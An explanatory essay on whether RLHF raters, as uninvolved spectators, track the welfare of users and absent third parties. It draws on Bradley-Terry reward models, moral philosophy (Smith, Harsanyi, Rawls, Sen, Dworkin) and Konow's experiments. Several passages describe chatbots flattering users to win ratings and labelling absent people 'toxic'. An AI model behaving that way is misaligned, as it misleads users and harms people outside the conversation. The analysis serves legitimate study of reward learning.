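# Spectator preferences versus stakeholder preferences as the target of reward learning

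## Who rates an AI system's behaviour, and who lives with the results?

In reward learning, developers collect people's verdicts on what an AI system does, infer a numerical score (the reward) from them, and train the system to maximize it. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person reads two answers from a chatbot and picks the better one. That person is often a spectator, who neither gains nor loses by the answer. The stakeholders are the user who asked and anyone else the answer affects. Welfare economists and moral philosophers have long asked how well an uninvolved judge can stand in for the people affected. RLHF makes this a practical question, because a system trained on ratings will produce more of whatever raters like, whether or not it benefits anyone.

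Suppose, for example, that a woman tells a chatbot that her flatmate has left his dishes in the sink for the third week running, that she stuck an angry note on his door, and that he called her controlling. She asks whether she was in the wrong. The chatbot could affirm her by saying that he is being inconsiderate and that a firm message would put a stop to it. Or it could tell her that her complaint about the dishes is fair, but that the note was harsh and she would do better to apologise for it and suggest a rota. She prefers the affirming answer, while a paid annotator who reads many such exchanges that day prefers the critical one. The flatmate would have opinions about both answers but never sees them.

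Chatbots sometimes judge people who aren't in the conversation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. One pattern that concerned them was the assistant labelling people in users' lives "toxic" or "narcissistic" and prescribing what to do about the relationship.

### From comparisons to a chatbot's habits

A language model first learns to predict text. With only that training, it tends to reproduce whatever its data contained, including abuse, so it needs further training to steer it. A program can often check a sum or a piece of code and reward the model for a correct answer, but no program can check advice about a flatmate. Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, illustrates the difference with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. A reader may prefer one, but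 neither is correct, so the reward has to be based on preference instead.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the simplest version of RLHF into four steps:

1. Annotators rank several outputs by some criterion, such as how harmful they are.
2. Where more than one annotator judged the same outputs, the developer combines their judgments, for instance by majority.
3. The developer uses the results to build a reward model, which can assign a score to any output.
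4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

Some related methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but they depend just as much on the raters.

The third step needs a rule that connects choices to scores. The usual one goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. In their model, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) sets it out, each option has a utility, and the chance that someone picks an option from a pair is proportional to that utility. Write each utility as exp(r), where r is the reward, and the rule becomes:

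P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The developer trains the reward model by adjusting r to make people's choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected).

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. The scale therefore has no zero point below which an answer does harm. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that the winning answer is often merely better than the alternatives shown, and that sometimes every answer shown is wrong. Training also discards most of the information about how strongly raters felt. Anthropic's early annotators marked their choices on an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, but training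 used only which answer they preferred. A wide gap between two scores therefore means that raters choose consistently, which they may do even when little is at stake for anyone.

Reinforcement learning then magnifies small differences. Developers usually add a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model. Suppose that model was equally likely to give answer A or answer B. At the optimum, the odds of A over B become exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). If A's reward is higher by 1 and β is 0.2, the odds are about 148 to 1. So if raters prefer A to B 73 times in 100, the chatbot can end up giving A rather than B more than 99 times in 100.

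### Who does the rating

Early work on RLHF, including a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, trained software agents on control problems, such as moving a simulated robot, where the results didn't affect anyone's life. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the method's move into language. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had people choose among four completions of a text. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used pairs instead, and only for summarising. By 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic were applying the method to general assistants, whose users act on the answers.

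Post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text, has since become much more elaborate. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) starts with OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which used human demonstrations, then a reward model fitted to human comparisons, then reinforcement learning against that model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek put large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems at the centre of its R1 model. Several recipes of 2026, though not all, train a group of specialist models, sometimes more than ten, in areas such as mathematics and coding. One general model then generates text and learns to match the relevant specialist on it, token by token.

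Ratings are now one of several inputs to training. Sharma and colleagues describe human feedback as still central to post-training, alongside synthetic data that developers generate from written specifications. Ratings matter most where no program can check the result, as in the dishes example.

Paid annotators have supplied much of the human data. Lambert describes professional workforces that produce it for the most popular models, following detailed instructions and working under contracts for which $500,000 is relatively small. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks. In Anthropic's early set-up, annotators talked with the model themselves before choosing between its answers, but conversations held for pay are rarely about the annotator's own life.

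Users also rate answers, through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in many products or, sometimes in ChatGPT, by picking one of two answers. Whether these clicks feed into training or only help to compare models depends on the product. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, see an advantage in user ratings because users know their own questions best, while an annotator may know nothing about the topic. But users can also click at random, so Cai and Li propose drawing the two answers from a stronger and a weaker model, estimating each user's attentiveness from how reliably that user favours the stronger one, and training only on the labels of attentive users. They judge answers by the share of the whole population that would prefer each one, so a careful user with unusual needs could look much like a careless one.

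Engineers have also faced the choice between spectators and stakeholders, though they describe it differently. Lambert mentions a question, inspired by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, about whether the person who writes the prompt should also rate the answers. Giving these jobs to different people might stop a chatbot from earning reward by flattering whoever wrote the prompt. It would also make every rater a spectator, and it makes long conversations hard to collect because someone has to choose an answer before the next turn can begin.

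Designers seldom label answers in bulk, yet they shape the labels. They write the annotators' instructions, and they may test annotators against model answers of their own. Coyne asks whether annotators then merely extend the designers' judgment, supply independent evidence or hold some authority themselves. Designers also write public rulebooks. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes one that the company trains its models towards and evaluates them against, with text from dozens of employees. (Final approval lies with "cross-functional stakeholders", a corporate use of the word for people with a say. Here a stakeholder is someone with something to gain or lose.)

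AI judges are the newest raters. A developer gives a language model written principles and has it pick the better answer. This costs far less than human labelling, and many new teams rely on it entirely, though Lambert reports that nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI labels behind the latest models. The developer can at least write principles that mention people who will never rate anything. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganises the company's rulebook around five values. One of them, care, includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That would cover the flatmate, but any person or AI applying the principle to his case still has only her account of him.

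### Two gaps

Experimental economists distinguish spectators from stakeholders by whether their pay depends on their choice. In a typical experiment on dividing money, a stakeholder chooses a division and receives one of the shares, while a spectator chooses a division for other people and receives a fixed fee. By this test, the woman and her flatmate are both stakeholders, and the flatmate is a non-user stakeholder.

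An annotator who rates a chatbot's advice on a flatmates' quarrel over washing up is a spectator with no stake in the quarrel. Unlike the spectators in the experiments, however, the annotator may have a stake in giving the expected rating, because developers can check ratings against pre-labelled examples or other annotators' ratings and may drop annotators who deviate too often. The chatbot's designers have a commercial interest in whether the user returns, but no stake in who washes up. An AI judge has no stake in the outcome either, and its principles come from people in the same position as the designers.

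To ask whether a rating matches what is good for someone, one needs some idea of what that is. Philosophers usually distinguish three accounts of welfare, of how well a life goes for the person living it:

- On hedonism, welfare consists in the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience.
- On preference accounts, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, or what they would want if they knew the relevant facts.
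- On objective-list accounts, some things, such as friendship, health and knowledge, are good for a person whether or not the person wants or enjoys them.

A highly rated answer can fail to produce a good result for two reasons. The spectator's rating may differ from the stakeholder's preference, as when the annotator favours the critical answer and the woman wants the affirming one. The stakeholder's preference may also conflict with her welfare, because acting on the affirming answer may leave her worse off.

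Accounts of welfare differ in how large a gap they allow between her preferences and her welfare. If welfare is the satisfaction of her actual preferences, there can be hardly any gap, though her wish for this answer may still conflict with her wish for a quiet home. If welfare is the satisfaction of the preferences she would have if she were informed, the gap comes from what she does not know. On a hedonist account, it comes from feelings she failed to foresee. On an objective-list account, losing a friend could make her worse off even if she never misses him.

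The gap between annotators' ratings and users' preferences can partly offset the gap between users' preferences and their welfare. In the quarrel, the annotator disagrees with the user and may judge what is good for her better than she does. Training annotators to predict users' choices would close the first gap, but in this case it would make the chatbot's advice worse. Agreement between annotators and users is therefore weak evidence that either group is tracking anyone's welfare.

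### What goes into a rating

It helps to take a rating apart. The following breakdown is this text's own device. For a rater i and an answer y,

rating of y by i = E_i[ Σ_j w_ij · v_ij ] + x_i(y)

Here v_ij is the rater's estimate of how well things go for person j in a given outcome, and w_ij is the weight the rater gives that person. The sum runs over everyone the answer affects. E_i is an average over possible outcomes, using the rater's own beliefs about what will follow from the answer. Everything else the rater cares about goes into x_i, including tone, length, good manners, fairness, and whether people should leave angry notes on doors at all.

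A rating can depart from welfare through any of these parts. The rater may be wrong about what will happen, may misjudge what an outcome is like for someone, may give some people less weight than others, or may be responding to something other than welfare. That last term covers several different things. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists what a reward model combines into one number, including honesty, format, length, taste, the annotator's culture and the interface the annotator used.

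The numbers in this example are invented, and the scores are used directly as r in the Bradley-Terry formula. The woman scores the affirming answer 6 and the critical one 5, so she prefers the affirming answer with probability 0.73. The annotator scores them 4 and 5, so the annotator prefers the affirming answer with probability 0.27. The value of each answer depends on what happens afterwards, compared with how things stood before she asked. After the affirming answer, she sends the firm message and the two stop speaking for weeks, which is worth −1 to her and −2 to him. After the critical one, she apologises and the rota more or less works, which is worth +1 to each.

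She could have reached her scores of 6 for the firm message and 5 for the apology as follows. She expects the firm message to make him give in, which she values at +3 for herself and −2 for him. She expects the apology to leave her with most of the dishes but in a friendlier flat, which she values at +1 for herself and +2 for him. She counts his welfare half as much as her own. She then adds 4 for the firm message because it is well written and on her side, and 3 for the apology because it is only well written. The table corrects one part at a time and keeps the earlier corrections.

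| Her rating | Affirming answer | Critical answer | Probability that she prefers the affirming answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| As she gives it | 3 + ½(−2) + 4 = 6 | 1 + ½(2) + 3 = 5 | 0.73 |
| With true beliefs about what follows, though she thinks he will shrug off the silence | −1 + ½(0) + 4 = 3 | 1 + ½(1) + 3 = 4.5 | 0.18 |
| With a true estimate of how the silence affects him | −1 + ½(−2) + 4 = 2 | 1 + ½(1) + 3 = 4.5 | 0.08 |
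| With equal weight on both of them | −1 − 2 + 4 = 1 | 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 | 0.02 |
| With the extra term removed | −1 − 2 = −3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.01 |

Her mistaken beliefs distort her choice the most here, and correcting them is enough to reverse it. With other numbers, the weights or the wish for an ally could matter most, and how much each correction contributes depends partly on the order of the corrections. The last two rows also differ in kind from the two above them. A false belief is an error on anyone's view, but equal weights are a moral assumption. Similarly, a rater who marks an answer down for being unfair, regardless of its effects, is judging by something other than welfare, which is not obviously a mistake.

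The annotator's scores have a more ordinary explanation. Suppose the annotator counts both flatmates equally, gives each answer 4 for clear writing, and expects the affirming answer to have no effect and the critical one to do a little good, +1 in total. The scores are then 4 and 5, which puts the answers in the right order but only 1 point apart, when the real difference in welfare is 5. A single recorded choice would be the same whether the difference was 1 or 5.

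A stakeholder sometimes judges better than a detached rater. For example, a man who has not spoken to his brother in three years asks for help with a first message. One draft is two plain lines proposing a coffee, and the other is a warm page about regret and forgiveness. The annotator scores the short draft 3 and the long one 5, and so prefers the short one with probability 0.12. The man scores them 6 and 4, which gives 0.88, because he knows that his brother reads long messages as accusations. He never typed that fact into the chat. The short draft turns out to be worth +2 to him and +1 to his brother, while the long one would have been worth -1 to each. The annotator meant well by both brothers but lacked a fact that only an insider had, which is the advantage Cai and Li see in user ratings.

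Suppose, finally, that a developer pools equal numbers of user and annotator labels on each pair of answers. The average preference is then 0.50 in both cases (from 0.73 and 0.27 for the quarrel, and 0.88 and 0.12 for the brothers). A reward model fitted to either set of labels would score the two answers equally, although in each case one of them is plainly better for everyone concerned. With four annotator labels to every user label, the pooled preference falls to 0.36 for the affirming answer in the quarrel and to 0.27 for the short message in the brothers' case. This change improves the advice about the flatmate but worsens the advice about the brother. The developer cannot tell from the labels alone which case is which, and neither the flatmate nor the brother has contributed a label.

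## When would an impartial observer's verdict match the welfare of those affected?

Users and annotators do not reliably pick the answer that is best for everyone concerned. Philosophers and economists have described several kinds of judge who might. Some wanted a judge of conduct whose verdicts would be fair, though a fair verdict is not necessarily the one that produces the best results for people. Others wanted a judge whose preferences would measure everyone's welfare.

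### Smith's impartial spectator

Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) starts from the premise that nobody can feel another person's feelings. A spectator can only form an idea of what a man on the rack suffers by imagining himself there, and what he then feels is weaker than what the victim feels. Smith calls this sympathy, and he uses the word for sharing any feeling, including joy and anger. He bases approval on sympathy. A spectator approves of a man's anger if he imagines himself in the man's place and finds that he would be about as angry. If he would be less angry, he thinks the man's anger is excessive.

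The spectator is therefore responding to the situation more than to what the person in it feels, and Smith gives examples where the spectator's feelings differ from that person's. A man who has lost his reason may laugh and sing while onlookers pity him, because they imagine being in his condition with their own reason intact. A mother who hears her sick baby moan dreads what may follow, though the baby feels only the discomfort of the moment. People even pity the dead for lying in a cold grave. If welfare consists in experience, these spectators have misjudged it. On an objective-list account, the pity for the madman could be correct, since losing one's reason may be bad for a person even if he doesn't mind.

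Sympathy also depends on whose story the spectator has heard. Smith observes that a furious man tends to turn strangers against himself, because they can see the danger to the people he is shouting at but don't know what those people did. Someone rating the advice about the dishes has the reverse problem, because they have heard only the woman's side.

Smith proposes two corrections, the first for partiality and the second for ignorance. On partiality, he writes that a man who expected to lose his little finger tomorrow would not sleep tonight, but would snore soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed China. Yet hardly anyone would sacrifice all those lives to save the finger. Smith explains that people learn to view competing interests as a third person with no connection to either side would, much as they learn that a distant mountain is bigger than the window they see it through.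 The second correction is needed because real onlookers praise and blame on false information. A person they have misjudged can appeal to an imagined "impartial and well-informed spectator", but Smith admits that the appeal may fail, because a unanimous crowd can shake anyone's confidence in what that spectator would think.

Even with both corrections, this spectator does not simply add up gains and losses. Smith holds that a poor man must not steal from a rich one, even if the theft would help the thief far more than it would hurt the victim. That verdict is impartial, since it would be the same whoever the two men were, but following it results in less welfare.

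### Firth's ideal observer

Smith was largely describing how people do judge. In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth, in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, turned the idea into an account of what moral statements mean. To call an act right, on this account, is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, roughly with approval. Firth required six things of such an observer:

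- Omniscience about non-moral facts. Firth left moral facts out because defining rightness by the reactions of someone who already knows what is right would be circular.
- Omnipercipience, the ability to imagine all those facts vividly and at once, including what an experience is like for the person having it.
- Disinterestedness, meaning no stake in the fortunes of particular people.
- Dispassionateness, meaning no emotions such as jealousy or personal hatred that attach to particular people.
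- Consistency.
- Normality in all other respects.

An omnipercipient observer vividly imagines what other people feel, whereas the pain Smith's onlooker imagined was only a faint copy of the real one. But none of the ideal observer's listed traits makes it care only about welfare. A fully informed, vividly imaginative and perfectly calm observer might still disapprove of breaking a promise when breaking it would leave everyone better off. It is also not obvious that two ideal observers would always agree, since normal people don't.

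The philosopher Jason Kawall stresses that in ideal observer theories, acts are right because the observer would favour them; the observer does not detect a rightness that already existed. An annotator's approval does not make an act right. It is at most evidence of what an ideal observer would approve, and a further argument has to connect that approval with anyone's welfare.

### Harsanyi's equal chance of being anyone

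The economist John Harsanyi supplied such an argument in papers of 1953 and 1955. Everyone, he thought, has personal preferences, which favour oneself and one's family and friends, and also moral preferences, which appear in the perhaps rare moments when one takes an impartial view. The argument describes what those moral preferences must look like:

1. An observer compares outcomes for a society of n people as if he had the same chance, 1/n, of turning out to be each of them.
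2. Being person i means having that person's tastes as well as that person's circumstances. An observer who hates fish must not count a fish-lover's supper as a misfortune. So he values being person i in an outcome exactly as i values that outcome, at U_i.
3. The numbers U_1 to U_n are on a common scale, so that one unit means the same for everybody.
4. The observer is rational in the sense of expected utility theory. Faced with a gamble, he multiplies the utility of each result by its probability, adds up the products, and prefers the gamble with the highest total.
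5. His total for an outcome is therefore W = (1/n)U_1 + (1/n)U_2 + … + (1/n)U_n, or W = (1/n) Σ U_i.

This is the average utility of the people concerned. It becomes utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most welfare, if we also assume that the observer's ranking is the morally correct one and that U_i measures how well i's life goes.

In the flatmates' quarrel, the true effects on the two flatmates average −1.5 for the affirming answer and +1 for the critical one. An observer who might turn out to be either flatmate would want the chatbot to give the critical answer.

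Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* also sets out Harsanyi's second argument for the same conclusion, which does not use the imagined observer. The argument assumes that each person's ranking of gambles and the overall ranking obey expected utility theory, and that a gamble is better overall whenever it is better for someone and worse for nobody. A weighted sum of individual utilities can then represent the overall ranking. If people's identities also make no difference, the weights are equal.

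Critics have attacked most of these mild-looking assumptions. Peter Diamond questioned whether expected utility theory should govern the overall ranking. If two people need the same indivisible medicine equally badly, giving it to one of them has the same expected total welfare as tossing a coin for it, although the coin seems fairer. Another objection is that unanimous preferences can rest on false beliefs. Two neighbours may both prefer to settle a dispute in court because each is certain of winning, but at least one of them is wrong. Greaves cites Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont for the principle behind this objection, that people are sovereign over their tastes but their factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference.

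Harsanyi largely agreed about factual error. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), he defines a person's utility by their informed preferences. For example, Ron has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he wrongly believes it is the best treatment. His informed preference is for medicine A, because he would want it if he knew the facts. An observer may correct a person's factual beliefs but not their values. If Peter chooses to become a historian, an observer can object that he has overestimated his talent or his chances of a job, but not that mathematics is the nobler subject, unless Peter cares about that too.

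This rule largely closes the gap between what a person wants and what is good for them, if one accepts an informed-preference account of welfare. Álvaro de Vita rejects that account in *Individual preferences and social justice*, arguing that Harsanyi's reliance on people's own preferences produces a defective morality and that comparisons of well-being need a standard that isn't subjective. There is also a practical difficulty, which Harsanyi acknowledges in a note. An observer has no direct access to the correct facts and must use the best information he has, so two observers with different information will attribute different informed preferences to Ron.

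### Do the utilities measure welfare?

The U_i in Harsanyi's formula are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which are derived from choices between gambles. If someone is indifferent between a quiet evening at home and a coin toss between a concert and a trip to the dentist, then her utility for the evening at home is halfway between her utilities for the other two. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that these utilities need not measure welfare, because they may also reflect how a person feels about taking risks.

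In an invented example, outcome X gives one person a welfare of 100 and another 0, while outcome Y gives each of them 36. Both people are cautious about risk, and the utilities that represent their choices between gambles are the square roots of their welfare. These utilities are 10 and 0 in X, averaging 5, and 6 each in Y, so Harsanyi's observer picks Y. But average welfare is 50 in X and only 36 in Y, so a utilitarian should pick X. Harsanyi's theorem is mathematically sound, but it doesn't show that the observer will pick the outcome with the higher average welfare.

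Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning the example's starting point. It is clear enough that 100 is better for a person than 36, and 36 better than 0, but much less clear what makes the step from 36 to 100 bigger than the step from 0 to 36. Greaves argues that the word "well-being" had no single numerical scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to fix one by means of gambles, and the dispute is about words. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't carry over well to reward models, because their scale comes from the consistency of raters' choices and not from gambles. Accepting Greaves's defence would still leave us needing a separate reason to think that consistency measures welfare.

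The common scale in step 3 is also a source of error, because it requires the observer to compare different people's utilities. People make such comparisons whenever they decide which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, suggests that one function gives everybody's utility from their position and psychological make-up. But nobody knows the true function, and Harsanyi expects significant errors, especially about people whose culture and background differ from the observer's.

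### Rawls's objection and the veil of ignorance

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that the sympathetic spectator wrongly merges separate people into one. The spectator takes on everybody's desires as though they were his own, then gives up some to satisfy others more fully, as a sensible person does with conflicting desires. A woman who skips a holiday to pay for a better kitchen gets the kitchen, but if the kitchen is someone else's, she gets nothing, however much total satisfaction increases.

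Rawls put stakeholders in the spectator's place. They choose the basic rules of their society for their own benefit, but from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their talents, their social position or even their attitude to risk. They also have no probabilities to work with. Rawls argued that they would protect themselves against the worst position, a policy called maximin. Suppose one set of rules gives three people 9, 9 and 0, and another gives each of them 5. Harsanyi's observer picks the first set because its average is higher (6 rather than 5), while Rawls's stakeholders pick the second because its worst position is better (5 rather than 0).

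Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality*, replied that maximin leads to absurd decisions. Someone who followed it would turn down a wonderful job in another city if getting there meant a flight that might conceivably crash. Rawls intended the rule for choosing a society's basic institutions, so the example counts against his view only if the rule has to apply to decisions in general.

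Utilitarians can also answer the charge that they merge separate people into one. Harsanyi's observer expects to live exactly one of the lives, so he never enjoys their total, and each life counts because it might be his. This makes him rather like one of Rawls's stakeholders, except that he assigns a probability to living each life. But this doesn't help the person who ends up with 0. Rawls's remaining objection is to adding up gains and losses across people, regardless of who adds them.

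Spectators and stakeholders behind a veil of ignorance can also disagree because of attitudes to risk. Konow (2008), in *The Moral High Ground*, gives the example of a risk-loving egalitarian who would want less redistribution behind the veil than as a spectator, because behind the veil he is gambling with his own prospects. Konow (2006), in *Is Fairness in the Eye of the Beholder*, prefers Smith's informed spectator partly because real people can come close to being one, whereas nobody can forget who they are. Experiments have since compared the two roles.

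### Two readers and one book

So far the observers have had no wishes of their own about how other people live. Real observers have plenty. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed how much trouble this can cause with an example about two people and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. As Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) sets out their preferences, from best to worst:

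- Lewd: Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, no one reads it.
- Prude: no one reads it, Prude reads it, Lewd reads it.

In Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), Lewd would enjoy the book but would enjoy corrupting Prude even more. Prude would rather suffer through it himself than leave it with Lewd, where he thinks it would do more damage.

Two principles that most people would accept conflict here. The liberal principle is that each person should decide what he reads. No one reading is therefore better than Prude reading, because Prude prefers it, and Lewd reading is better than no one reading, because Lewd prefers it. The Pareto principle is that an outcome everyone prefers is better, and both men prefer Prude reading to Lewd reading. These judgments form a cycle in which Lewd reading is better than no one reading, which is better than Prude reading, which is better than Lewd reading.

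An example with invented scores shows where the problem comes from. Lewd gets 2 if he reads the book himself and 3 if Prude reads it. Prude gets −2 if he reads it himself and −3 if Lewd reads it. These scores match both men's rankings.

| Outcome | Lewd | Prude | Total | Total from each man's own reading only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prude reads | 3 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| No one reads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
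| Lewd reads | 2 | −3 | −1 | 2 |

Leaving out what each man feels about the other's reading reverses the whole order. Their agreement that Prude should read the book depended entirely on their interest in each other's affairs. Some philosophers answer Sen by treating a right as control over a choice, which its holder may use as he likes, even to make a bargain that Prude will read and Lewd won't. That may defend liberalism against Sen's argument, but it doesn't make the bargain good for Prude.

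### Counting other people's approval

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), called preferences like these external. A personal preference is for one's own enjoyment of something, and an external preference is for what other people should get or do. Dworkin argued that counting external preferences violates the utilitarian commitment to count everyone equally. Suppose a town can build a pool or a theatre, and some residents who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their votes, each swimmer gets the weight of his admirers' preferences as well as his own.

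The effect can be much worse than in the pool example. A man dances badly in the park every evening, and it is the best part of his day. He doesn't disturb his twenty neighbours, but they believe that grown men should behave with dignity. If the council bans him, he loses 10 and each neighbour gains 1 from approving of the ban, so the total is 20 − 10 = +10, which favours the ban. With nine neighbours, the total would be 9 − 10 = −1, which favours letting him dance. Whether he may dance therefore depends on how many people disapprove, even if his dancing stays the same.

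Harsanyi at first excluded only antisocial preferences, such as those from sadism, envy and malice. By 1992 he held that all external preferences should be excluded from social utility. Either exclusion can leave out part of people's welfare. If the neighbours feel happier after the ban, a hedonist has to regard their pleasure as part of their welfare, and ignoring it is a moral decision about which welfare should count. Excluding external preferences is also hard in practice. Dworkin pointed out that a white student's wish for white classmates may look like a personal preference about his own education but depend on contempt for other people. A record of the student's choices would not show whether it did.

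A more basic objection to discarding every external preference is that sympathetic ones carry information about other people's welfare. People who campaigned against slavery without ever being at risk of it had external preferences, and they were right. A passer-by who winces at the way a father speaks to his son may have noticed a harm that the boy is too young or too frightened to report. But an analyst who has already counted the boy's suffering in full should not count the passer-by's concern as a second harm.

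Cost-benefit analysts, who add up what people would pay for a project and compare the total with its cost, face this problem whenever people care about each other. Suppose a safety device is worth 10 to Ben but would cost him 12 in tax, so he is better off without it. His sister Ann values his gains and losses at half their worth to him. Asked what she would pay for Ben to have the device, she says 5. The analyst adds this to Ben's 10, gets 15, and approves the project because it costs only 12. That total includes Ann's concern for Ben's safety but omits her concern for his money. Once she learns that he would be 2 worse off overall, she values the project at −1 and opposes it.

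Ann's case is different if seeing Ben safe would improve her own mood, because that improvement is a benefit to her and should be counted once in the sum. It is also different if she cares about his safety but not about his money. Her 5 then reflects a wish to override his judgment about what the device is worth, and whether to count it is a question about paternalism.

An annotator is a spectator, and a spectator's preference about someone else's quarrel is by definition an external preference. If external preferences don't count toward total welfare, an annotator's approval adds nothing to the value of an answer and is useful only as evidence of how the answer affects other people.

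### What a rater would have to be like

Write a rating, as before, as E_i[ Σ_j w_ij · v_ij ] + x_i(y). For differences between ratings to equal differences in total welfare, the following conditions are enough:

- The rater foresees what will follow from each answer, or at least gives each possible result the right probability.
- Each v_ij equals how well things would really go for person j. On Harsanyi's account j's informed preferences settle this, and the rater's opinion of them is irrelevant. The values for different people share a common unit.
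- The weights w_ij are equal, and the sum includes everyone affected, whether or not they took part in the conversation.
- The extra term x_i is the same for every answer. This rules out a taste for long answers and a wish to see other people behave with dignity. It also rules out Smith's refusal to let the poor man steal.
- The rater reports the result honestly, and the method of recording it preserves how much better one answer is than another.

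A developer who only needs to know which answer is better for those affected can tolerate some error in the observer's judgment. Errors don't change the order if they are smaller than the real difference between the answers, or if they cancel out. In the flatmates' case, the annotator got the order right despite a wrong forecast.

Harsanyi defined his observer to weigh everyone equally and care only about their utility, and Firth defined his to know all the facts. A conscientious annotator can try to weigh the flatmates equally and ignore an answer's style, but lacks the information to foresee the weeks of silence or to know what they would be like for the flatmate.

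## Do uninvolved people divide goods differently from people with a stake?

Economists have tested whether people treat others equally when they have nothing to gain. They compare the spectator game, where someone paid a fixed fee divides money between two other people, with the dictator game, where the person dividing it keeps one of the shares. Using the same task and rules in both games shows how having a stake affects the division.

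### What a stake does to a verdict

Konow studied moral judgments about written scenarios, which can be closer to real disputes than a division of cash. The 1,383 participants were students at an American university. In one of the six scenarios, they judged how much the Environmental Protection Agency should make a pulp mill reduce the waste it puts into a river. Some students read that they lived near the mill, some that they commuted to a job there, and some that the mill was in another part of the country. The other scenarios dealt with damages for a road accident, a hospital budget, wages, welfare and investment in a declining business. In every version Konow asked what should happen, which calls for a moral judgment even from students who read that they worked at the mill.

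The stakeholders still leaned towards their own side. On a scale from 0 to 100, opposing stakeholders' answers differed by about 14 points on average, and the spectators' average fell between theirs in all six scenarios. Konow takes this middle position as evidence that spectators are unbiased. This evidence is fairly weak, because both groups of stakeholders could share a mistake that spectators also make.

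The mill scenario shows how much a lack of facts can matter. Spectators given only the basic description wanted the mill to cut its waste by 42% on average. In *Is Fairness in the Eye of the Beholder*, Konow compares them with spectators who also learned what each cut would achieve. Cutting 30% would end the smell and eliminate 10 jobs, cutting 60% would also make the river safe for swimming and eliminate 20, and cutting all the waste would close the mill and eliminate all 400. These spectators wanted a 60% cut, which is 18 points higher. That difference is larger than the average distance between opposing stakeholders.

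Facts like these also brought the stakeholders together. The gap between opposing sides shrank from about 14 points to about 2, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Konow counts a fact as relevant if it shifts the spectators' average, and as irrelevant if adding it to the relevant facts leaves that average more or less where it was. When stakeholders read irrelevant facts as well, such as the opposing positions of the labour union and the homeowners' association, a gap of about 8 points remained. (Oddly, irrelevant facts on their own also narrowed the gap to about 8.)

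Spectators agreed with one another no more than stakeholders did. Relevant facts reduced the variance of the answers by more than 40% in both roles, and the role made no significant difference. The variance also fell by about half in a scenario about a magazine merger, where the added text contained no figures. This suggests that the students were not simply copying figures from the text, although more than half of the informed spectators in the mill scenario did choose one.

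All of these stakes were imaginary, and the effect of real stakes may be harder to remove through argument. Konow cites research by Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein in which telling bargainers which side they were on led to more disputes, because people interpreted the evidence in their own favour.

### Equal shares or shares in proportion to work

In another of Konow's scenarios, Adam and Bill share $100 for stuffing envelopes. Spectators who knew only that Adam had worked longer gave him $60 on average. Those who knew that he had worked 8 hours and Bill 3 gave him $73, almost exactly his proportional share.

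*Equity versus Equality* (Konow, Saijo and Akai, a 2016 working paper that appeared in a journal in 2020) tested the same preference with real earnings. The 432 participants were students, half in Los Angeles and half in Osaka. Everyone except the spectators spent six minutes preparing letters for posting, at $1 or 150 yen a letter. The experimenters then paired fast workers with slow ones and pooled each pair's earnings. In one version, a spectator who knew how many letters each worker had prepared divided the pool. In a second, one of the two workers divided it, and neither knew who the other was. In a third, the worker dividing the money had first met the other face to face.

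| Who divided the money | Closest to proportional | Closest to equal | Closest to taking everything | Share for someone who did 30% of the work | Share for someone who did 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectator | 81% | 19% | n/a | 30% | 68% |
| Anonymous stakeholder | 57% | 30% | 13% | 44% | 71% |
| Stakeholder who had met the other | 45% | 49% | 6% | 44% | 63% |

The last two columns follow from the straight lines that Konow and colleagues fitted to the divisions:

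share of the money = a + b × share of the letters

Strict proportionality would give a = 0 and b = 1, and strict equality would give a = 0.5 and b = 0. The fitted values of a and b were 0.01 and 0.96 for spectators, 0.24 and 0.67 for anonymous stakeholders, and 0.30 and 0.47 for stakeholders who had met. For both stakeholder groups, the share is what the person dividing the money took.

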